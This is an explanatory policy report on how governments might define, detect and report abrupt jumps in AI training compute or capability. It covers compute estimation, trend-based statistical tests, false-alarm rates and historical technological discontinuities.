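# Defining and reporting abrupt jumps in AI training compute or capability

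## What is a jump in AI progress, and who would need to know of one?

A jump in AI progress is an abrupt rise in the computing power used to train a model, or in what a model can do, that is larger than expected from the earlier trend or a recorded forecast. The trend matters because AI has grown so fast since about 2010 that a tenfold increase can be ordinary. A government that wants warning of unusual increases needs a way to recognise them and must decide whom to tell first.

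### Compute and capability

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as 3.5 × 7.1, the example in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). People often confuse this count with FLOP per second (commonly written FLOPS), which measures a chip's speed.

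*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a common legal threshold, would take some 530,000 of these chips a week, or about 20,000 of them half a year. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so a real run would need more chips or more time. At the optimistic rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, such a run cost around $70 million in 2024, which keeps small firms well below the threshold.

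Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. But it measures risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error on the training task), lower loss tends to go with more capability, and more capability with more risk. All three relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

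Better algorithms loosen the links further. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a developer could use the same hardware each year and still build better models. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for such gains, so that equal amounts should give equal capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early statement of the idea, compares the compute used to train the models of 2018 with the compute needed to reach the same capability by scaling up the methods of 2012. Raw compute in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold and measured efficiency 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. It was unclear even then how well the 25-fold figure represented AI as a whole.

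The adjustment can also vary with scale. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a model with 10^5 parameters and a factor of ten on a model with 10^15. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the gain as a function f(C), where a new algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to reach the result an old one reaches with C. A single quoted multiplier is the value f(C₀) at a chosen reference amount C₀. The multiplier can seem to grow over the years merely because training runs got bigger, even if both algorithms stayed the same. This is awkward for a reporting rule, because two companies with identical models could give different figures for effective compute by choosing different reference points. *GATE* notes that major labs nonetheless use effective compute in their planning.

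The alternative is to measure capability, meaning what a model can do, by giving it tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark stops being informative once models get full marks, so Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, combines nearly 40 of them into one score. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents that score as a way to follow trends over longer periods and perhaps to reveal changes of pace. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8 on the index, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

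Tests capture gains that a FLOP count misses, such as those from improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Tests can also mislead, because many of them give no credit for a nearly right answer, so a modest improvement in the underlying skill can raise the score sharply. On a task with ten steps that must all be correct, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 60%.

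### Fast progress, jumps and changes of slope

On an ordinary chart of training compute, the newest models tower over the page and everything from before 2020 lies flat along the bottom. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. If compute starts at C₀ and grows g-fold every year, then after t years

log C = log C₀ + t × log g

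which is the equation of a straight line with slope log g. Growth of 4× a year gives a factor of ten every 20 months, and 5× a year gives one every 17.

Fast progress at a steady rate is a steep straight line on a log scale, not a jump. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that training compute grew 4–5× a year between 2010 and May 2024. It then checked that rate by extrapolating from GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

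| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Projected at 4× a year | Projected at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |

GPT-4 used nearly 70 times the compute of GPT-3 but was not a jump, because it falls between the two projections. The same calculation for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), the largest training run in Epoch AI's current summary, gives a range of roughly 3.5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so it was also on trend.

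This is partly hindsight, though. Epoch AI concedes that a forecaster with data only up to mid-2020 could have chosen growth rates anywhere from about 3× to 7× a year. For March 2023, those rates give forecasts from about 6 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a more than tenfold range. The wider the range of forecasts, the larger a rise has to be to count as a jump.

A jump appears as a point, or a run of points, clearly above the trend line. The usual examples in compute are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind. Most of their compute went into simulated games, and Epoch AI leaves both systems out of its preferred fit. Including them lowers the estimated growth rate since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, so an old jump can change the trend used to judge later ones.

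A lasting change in the slope of the trend is a separate case, in which no single model has to stand out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster from April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A model six months ahead of trend brings the schedule forward once, by six months, but if the slope doubles, the field is a year ahead of the old schedule after one year and two years ahead after two.

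Changes of slope are hard to see on a chart. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the revenue of frontier AI companies on a logarithmic scale. The result looks close to a straight line, even though revenue grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8× in the first part of 2026.

A jump and a change in slope can also happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted one line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another to non-reasoning models. On three of four measures, the reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Those three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but a year of earlier data is too little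 to rule it out. The analysis came out in April 2026, some nineteen months after the first reasoning models, and still could not determine a precise growth rate. A developer with one surprising new model has far less data and cannot know whether the model is a single jump or the first point on a steeper line.

### Three kinds of trigger

A reporting rule needs a trigger, the condition that starts the duty to report. A level trigger starts it when a value crosses a fixed line. For example, a company might have to notify a regulator once a training run passes 10^26 FLOP. A change trigger starts it when a value rises by more than a set amount or faster than expected, such as when a new model scores ten points above the company's own forecast on a capability index. An event trigger starts it when a specified event occurs, such as the theft of a model's weights (the parameters that let anyone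 with suitable hardware run the model).

Level triggers are simple to apply but poorly suited to finding jumps. With growth at 4–5× a year, every frontier developer soon passes any fixed threshold, after which crossing it is no longer unusual. A newcomer could also go from 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP in one step, a 90-fold rise, without reaching the 10^26 threshold. Change triggers are designed to catch such a rise, but someone has to choose the baseline, and the GPT-3 example suggests that people could disagree widely about it. Event triggers need no baseline, but a model can become far more capable without any theft or accident to report.

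Level and change triggers can each be quantity-based or capability-based. A quantity-based trigger is based on an amount, such as FLOP, and a capability-based trigger is based on what testers find a model can do.

### Why the warning might matter

Adaptation lag is the delay between the arrival of a new capability and society's adjustment to it. Security teams need time to patch software, and legislatures need longer to write rules. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that when AI speeds up AI research, researchers, executives, policymakers and the public all have less time to notice what is happening, understand it and step in.

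When progress is steady, even if it is very fast, an agency can prepare early by extending the trend to predict roughly what is coming. A jump takes away that head start. Suppose hospitals need twelve months to harden their networks against a certain kind of automated attack, and the trend suggests that the first model capable of it is twelve months away. If the model arrives eight months early, the hospitals have only four months to prepare. If its developer then uses it privately for three months and the release is the first public sign of it, the hospitals have no reason to hurry until three months after it arrives.

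Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, is already normal. Toner and colleagues report that frontier companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, and one company employee at the workshop described using internal tools to build about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. Toner and colleagues worry most about a large acceleration inside a company that has few outward effects until the results are suddenly very large. Some more recent, second-hand evidence points to a gap between inside and outside views. The website Globaia, summarising a METR assessment dated 5 November 2026, says METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about doubled. On one benchmark trend, METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's published one, mainly because METR counted newer,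 unreleased models.

None of this makes a dangerous jump likely. The workshop participants disagreed widely about the likelihood, and some expected the parts of research that are hard to automate to slow the rest. Others thought a system that excels at AI research might still need a lot of data and slow trial and error before it could do much in other fields, which would give governments some time. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence gathered in advance will settle the dispute. The case for a report is therefore that it is a precaution with little burden, and that case weakens as the report becomes more burdensome or less informative.

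### Possible recipients

A regulator can impose duties and penalties, so a rule that requires reports to one needs a threshold that companies can identify in advance. Heim and Koessler prefer easily measured metrics because they provide this legal certainty. A FLOP count provides it, unlike a standard such as "surprisingly capable." However, workshop participants with government experience spoke well of how willingly companies already share information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give company lawyers more say over what is shared.

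A testing institute needs evidence it can examine, since a number alone would be of little use to it. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works with developers through voluntary partnerships. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and wants CAISI to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. METR's work with Anthropic gives an idea of what such testing involves. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, it found that a staff survey had too small a sample and too coarse a set of questions to reveal much about overall risk. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's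 report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and that METR had seen some of this material through other joint work. A rule built around testers would have to define which records a company hands over and how much the testers may publish.

Other developers could use a warning to check their own models for the same capability. But they are also competitors, and a notice that explained how the jump came about would help them repeat it. The rule would therefore have to ensure that notices describe the hazard without revealing the method, which may be difficult for a new training technique.

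The public is least able to use technical detail or to check a company's claims. According to Globaia, even after METR's November assessment, outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR thought ideal. Toner and colleagues suggest giving detailed and sensitive information to government and a more general account to everyone else. A legislature that did this would have to write two definitions of what to report, and decide whether the public version may come later.

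## How can an unexpected jump be told from fast but expected progress?

Every test for a jump compares a new result with an expected one. There are at least five ways to make that comparison, and they can give different answers for the same model. Suppose the record for training compute has grown 5× a year over ten records set eight months apart, and the latest, at 10^26 FLOP, is exactly on the trend line. Eight months later, a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, when the trend line would have given about 2.9 × 10^26.

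### Five definitions

The simplest definition is a ratio to the previous record:

R = x₁ / x₀

where x₀ is the old record and x₁ the new value. Here R is 10. Anyone with the two numbers can check it, but it ignores the time between them. At 5× a year, a tenfold rise is ordinary after 17 months and astonishing after two.

A ratio also needs a scale with a true zero, which FLOP has and capability indices lack. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together from a large table of scores. The fit is equally good if all the values shift up or down by the same amount, so the zero point is arbitrary. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, a ratio of 1.66. On Epoch AI's public index, the ratio between the same two models is 1.19.

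Time ahead of trend brings in the calendar. It is the time the earlier trend would have taken to reach the new value, less the time that actually passed. For a trend that adds r units a year, the formula is

A = (x₁ − x₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

and for one that multiplies by g every year it is

A = log(x₁ / x₀) / log g − (t₁ − t₀)

In the invented case, a tenfold rise would take about 17 months at the earlier growth rate but took eight, so the model is about nine months ahead. The calculation requires at least two earlier records to estimate a growth rate, and a decision about whether the trend is linear or exponential. It is unreliable when the earlier trend is nearly flat, because dividing by a rate close to zero can make a small improvement look like a lead of centuries. It also ignores scatter, so a nine-month lead means little if records often fall a year off the trend.

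A prediction interval takes the scatter into account. An analyst fits a line to the logarithms of the earlier values and calculates the range in which the next point should fall, usually with 95% probability. The new value y₁ (also a logarithm) counts as a jump if

y₁ > ŷ + q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₁ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where ŷ is the value on the line, s is the standard deviation of the earlier points around it, n is their number and t̄ is their average date. The multiplier q depends on n and on the chosen probability. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new point's own scatter and the other two terms for uncertainty about the line, which grows as the line extends beyond the data.

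Suppose the ten earlier records scatter around the line by 0.2 on a base-10 log scale, a factor of about 1.6. Then q is 2.31 and the upper limit is 3.6 times the trend value, or just under 1.06 × 10^27 FLOP. The new model, nine months ahead of trend, falls just below this limit, so it does not count as a jump. With a very long history, the limit would be 2.5 times the trend value and the model would count as a jump. With only five earlier records, the limit would be 8.4 times the trend value. A new benchmark, which has few earlier records, therefore needs a much larger rise to meet this definition. Many charts shade a narrower band that shows only the uncertainty of the line, and using that band as the limit will flag ordinary models as jumps.

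The fourth definition is a statistical break in slope. The classical method compares one straight line through all the data with two separate lines, before and after a candidate date:

F = [(S₀ − S₁) / 2] / [S₁ / (n − 4)]

S₀ is the sum of squared distances from the single line, and S₁ is the same sum for the two lines together. A large F means that the two lines fit much better. Usually nobody knows the date in advance, so the analyst calculates F for every plausible date and takes the largest. Searching many dates makes a large F more likely to occur by chance, so the critical value has to be higher.

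Each line needs enough points of its own. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019), which uses a test from this family, excludes break dates close to either end of the data and advises caution when the estimated break falls near them. The invented case has only one point after the possible break, so no test is possible. This is a serious drawback for a warning system, whose users care most about the newest data.

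The method can also find a break when nothing abrupt happened. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that if the true trend is a smooth curve, such as a polynomial of degree two or more, the test becomes almost certain to report a break as data accumulate. If AI progress were curving gradually upwards on a log scale, an analyst could still report a precise date on which it accelerated.

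Ho and colleagues tried a simpler version on AI capability. They used an algorithm to choose a breakpoint in the scores of the best models and counted an acceleration when the slope after it was at least twice the slope before. In simulated data where the pace really doubled and noise was moderate, the method found the change within two to three months. In simulated data with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method never missed one, fewer than a quarter of the accelerations it reported would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest using it to flag cases for further investigation.

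On the real data, the slope ratio at the April 2024 break was 1.95, just under the paper's own threshold of 2. The speed-up in METR's time horizon that year offers only partial support, because the two measures cover many of the same models and so are not independent.

Finally, a jump can be a result outside a forecast that someone wrote down beforehand:

x₁ > Q₉₅

where Q₉₅ is a value that the forecaster gave only a 5% chance of being passed. Only this definition tests whether anyone was surprised. With the other four, an analyst can draw the baseline after seeing the result. Ho and colleagues, for instance, extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's models. But they did so afterwards, and they say openly that they chose the date because reasoning models arrived just then. A straight line would have been too low, but nobody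 is on record as having relied on it.

Their paper also contains a checkable forecast, which extends the trend to October 2028 and converts the result into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and the upper end of the range is more than ten times the lower. Still, a horizon of a year in October 2028 would be above the range, and therefore a surprise by a standard that existed in 2025.

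Whether a jump is unexpected depends partly on who makes the forecast. In the invented case, the developer chose 10^27 FLOP months in advance, so the amount of compute could surprise only outsiders. A capability result can surprise the developer too, but a developer that has to report every surprise has a reason to forecast a very wide range. A regulator could check for this over time, since about one result in twenty should exceed a correctly set 95% upper limit. If none of 100 independent results did, the limits were almost certainly too high, because correctly set limits would produce that outcome less than 1% of the time. A regulator can't check a single forecast this way, even an important one. The forecast also has to specify the test conditions, including the tools and the number of attempts allowed, or the developer can argue later that the result was not comparable.

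### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts used time ahead of trend to look for jumps in other technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group wanted to know how common such jumps are, as a starting point for expectations about AI.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search for likely cases. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures with usable data, but did not finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions. They skipped measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

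For each new point, they calculated the past rate of progress as the average rate between a starting point and the latest earlier point, not from a line of best fit. They judged by eye whether a trend was linear or exponential, and leaned towards exponential when an upward curve was doubtful. When growth sped up, they generally began a new trend at the third point. In their worked example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the past rate, but only five years have passed, so the new point is 95 years ahead.

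AI Impacts counted a point as a discontinuity if it was at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large one if it was at least 100 years ahead. A researcher then called the discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a definite departure from it. Across 38 trends, the study found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large and only 20 were robust. For the other 68, more than three quarters, the earlier trend was judged too unclear to establish a definite departure.

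Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust:

| Event | Date | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2600 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
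| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

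Some of these jumps also began a period of faster growth. The record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. An observer in 1987 who treated the new material as a one-off would have badly underestimated progress in the following years.

The researchers looked for jumps where they expected to find them, so they describe their finding that 32% of trends had a large robust discontinuity as at best an upper limit for technology in general. AI Impacts' earlier page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* called the base rate for all technologies extremely low, based on about five verified examples. The later count is higher, but nobody has drawn the random sample of trends needed to settle the rate. On average, only 1.4% of new data points in a trend in the later study were large robust discontinuities.

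The results also depend heavily on the assumed curve. If ship size was growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But Royal Navy ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for the missing data on all ships, also fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises more and more steeply towards a fixed date. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead. An average between two points also has no margin of error, so one researcher's opinion determined which ten jumps were called "robust", and another researcher might have chosen a different ten. A prediction interval would have given a probability instead.

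AI Impacts left out cases in which a measure goes from zero to some positive number, because any such step is infinitely far ahead of a flat trend. This exclusion matters more for AI than for ships, since a model that does something no earlier model could do is among the cases a government would most want to hear about. AI Impacts argues that if the new ability matters, some broader measure that was already rising should jump as well. That is plausible for economic output, but less reassuring for a rare and dangerous skill, where the broader measure might be the number of successful attacks.

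### Why a ten-year bar does not suit AI

Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump that passed the ten-year threshold. In computer chess, the best programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018, and the largest step, in 2007, equaled slightly more than five years of earlier progress. In image recognition, AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition and helped start the current wave of AI, was less than ten years ahead of a trend based on only two years of earlier results.

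A bar in years is a different hurdle in every field. If a quantity grows g-fold a year, a result A years ahead of trend is larger than expected by a factor of

M = g^A

| Time ahead of trend | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.10 | 1.05 million | 9.8 million |
| 1 year | 1.01 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 months | 1.005 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 1.002 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

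For a technology that improves by 1% a year, a ten-year jump is a gain of about 10%. For training compute, which grows 5× a year, it is an increase of 5^10, or about 9.8 million times. If the trend called for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to use about 5 × 10^33, which would take about 26 trillion A100 chips running for a week at their full rated speed. No such run is going to happen, so a rule that required a ten-year jump would never apply to compute. The threshold would also be very high for capability. Ho and colleagues put recent progress at 0.55 units a year on their scale, so a ten-year jump would be 5.5 units, more than five times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

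Bars measured in months of progress make more sense, but they are hard to apply when the trend is uncertain. In mid-2020, a forecaster could have defended growth rates from 3× to 7× a year. After only six months, forecasts at those two rates differ by a factor of 1.5, about as much as a three-month jump at 5× a year. A three-month bar can therefore work only if someone updates the baseline at least every few months or knows the growth rate much better than forecasters did in 2020.

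Frequent updates to the baseline can hide a lasting acceleration. If growth rises from 5× to 10× a year and the analyst refits the trend line after every model, the new pace soon becomes the expected one and models are no longer flagged as jumps, even though progress is now far ahead of the schedule that governments planned for. One solution is to keep two baselines, a recent one to detect abrupt rises and an older, frozen one to show how far the field has moved from earlier plans.

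### How many false alarms to expect

Chance alone will push some results above any limit. Suppose a regulator follows 10 new models a year on 20 measures each, and raises an alarm whenever a result lies above the upper end of a 95% prediction interval. That end cuts off 2.5% of results. In a year with no real jumps the regulator should still expect

10 × 20 × 0.025 = 5

false alarms. The chance of getting through the year without one is less than 1%. If the limit is three standard deviations above the trend, chance pushes only 0.135% of results over it, and the expected number falls to about 0.3 a year, or one false alarm every three or four years.

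A stricter limit also misses more real jumps. A model whose true position is two standard deviations above the trend will exceed the 95% limit about half the time, but the three-standard-deviation limit only about 16% of the time.

The calculation assumes that results are normally distributed around the trend line, and that the regulator has the right line, knows the scatter and checks each model once on each measure. The most worrying assumption is that the line is right. If ordinary progress has drifted one standard deviation above an outdated line, the expected number of false alarms rises from 5 to about 34 with the 95% limit, and from 0.3 to nearly 5 with a limit of three standard deviations.

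Assuming that errors are normally distributed matters mainly for the stricter limit. Ho and colleagues ran four statistical tests on their model's errors, and three of the four rejected normality. If extreme errors are somewhat more common than under a normal distribution, for example if they follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the 95% limit still gives about 5 false alarms a year. The three-standard-deviation limit gives about 1.2, four times as many as with normal errors.

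The 20 measures will also be correlated, because a model that does well on one mathematics test tends to do well on the next. The expected number of false alarms stays at 5, but they arrive in clusters. In the extreme case, where all 20 measures always move together, each model has a 2.5% chance of setting off all 20 alarms at once. About 78% of years would then pass without any alarm, and in the others the regulator would usually get 20 together. This would look like overwhelming evidence of a jump, even though the 20 alarms would contain no more information than one.

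Real benchmarks are closer to this extreme than to independence. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two components account for most of the variation in scores. One is general capability. The other is a profile common among Claude models, which are strong at programming and weaker at vision and mathematics. A regulator should therefore count how many models trigger alarms rather than the total number of alarms, and give little weight to agreement among similar tests. Repeating a test with fresh questions helps if the first score was a chance measurement error, but not if the trend line was wrong.

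### Choosing the metric, the starting date and the comparison group

The choice of metric can change whether progress counts as an unexpected jump, even when the models and tasks stay the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, while a separate model wrote the code for all of them. It used two metrics to compare the models with the best human expert on each of eight tasks. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of the time taken to reach them.

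The trend in the leading models' compute multiplier broke sharply in December 2025, when its doubling time fell from 14 months to 3. The performance multiplier had no significant break (p = 0.12), and a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months fits the whole period. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 19-fold, from 0.12 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose only about twofold, from 0.53 to 1.14.

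The two results are compatible, because a researcher who reaches a good answer in half the time doesn't necessarily reach a better one. A p-value of 0.12 is also consistent with a break that the data were too noisy to reveal. The break in the compute multiplier is fairly robust. It appeared in at least 91% of resampled datasets under nearly every variation that Jaffe and Sherburn tried, and in 82% when they dropped the two newest models. The apparent break could still be a smooth curve that two straight lines happen to fit well. A company that chose its metric after the tests could truthfully report either a dramatic acceleration or none.

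Nuclear weapons are an older example. They were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. The kind of metric also seems to matter more generally. In the study, trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, while trends closer to overall performance averaged 0.3. Training compute is arguably more like ship size, since a developer with enough money can decide to use more of it. The performance group had only six trends, so the difference is weak evidence at most.

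The slope of the trend depends on the starting date. Ho and colleagues get 0.55 units a year from data that begin in 2023, and 0.42 when they add the sparser results from earlier years. A model that scores 0.6 units above a record set exactly a year before is one month ahead of the steeper trend and five months ahead of the shallower one. Either starting date is defensible, since the older data are thin but excluding them leaves less history to learn from.

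The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. METR fits an exponential curve to its time-horizon data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits S-shaped curves to the same kind of data, one for base models and one for reasoning, and predicts that capabilities will level off in the near future unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. If growth continued at METR's rate, it would be expected progress by METR's baseline but an increasingly large jump by the S-curve baseline.

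The trend also depends on whose models are included. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects METR's data to 2030 from a line through 10 of the 32 models, those with "gpt" in their names. This is reasonable for an illustration but would make a poor regulatory baseline, because it leaves out every other company's models and OpenAI's models with different names, such as o1.

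When a company is catching up, whether its new model counts as an unexpected jump can depend on whether it is compared with the company's own trend or the field's. Suppose compute grows 5× a year across the field, and a company two years behind the leaders draws level with them in its next model. That model uses 25 times the compute the company's own trend implied, which puts it two years ahead of that trend but exactly on the field's. The rest of the world has already had time to adjust to models of this size, but the company may never have had to secure or test one.

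## What would count as a jump in training compute?

All of these comparisons need a compute figure for each model, and the developers of the largest models rarely publish one. Outsiders estimate it instead, but many of their estimates are too rough to reveal a jump smaller than several months of progress.

### How to count the operations

An analyst who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can count the operations directly. For most language models the formula is

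C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes in training, including repeats. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice that work to calculate how the parameters should change. That makes six operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N covers only that fraction.

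The other main method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice, typically 30–50% in a large training run. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the training compute of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days of training on V100s, each rated at 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

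Epoch AI does not adjust training compute for arithmetic precision, although chips work faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's H800 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could therefore record up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

When a developer reveals too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve of scores against compute for models with known figures, then finds the compute that would match the new model's scores. When tested on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. This method is no use for finding jumps in compute, because a model that scored well thanks to a better algorithm would appear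 to have used more compute than it did.

Epoch AI labels its estimates by their likely error. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. If compute grows 5× a year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about 17 months and a factor of 31 more than two years. *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from about twice GPT-3's to more than Grok 4's.

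### What a count may leave out

Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act describes a broader total that includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. A company that changed its definition between two models could create an apparent jump or hide a real one.

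Experiments and failed runs make up much of the difference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Much of the research also serves several models, which makes it hard to assign to any one of them.

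Leaving reinforcement learning out of a count of training compute is harder to justify now than it was a few years ago. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so counting only the tokens used to update the model gives too low a total. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the long first stage on general data, as for post-training, which is everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning. New techniques from about September 2024 made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months,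 but doubts that this could last much more than a year.

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute can leave total training compute almost unchanged. Suppose pre-training stays at 100 units while reinforcement learning grows from 1 to 10, then to 100, then to 1,000. The first tenfold increase raises the total by 9%, from 101 to 110. The second raises it by 82%, to 200, and the third multiplies it by 5.5, to 1,100. Something like this may have happened at xAI. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates total compute at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a difference well within the estimates' margin of error. A rule requiring separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning would have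 revealed the change.

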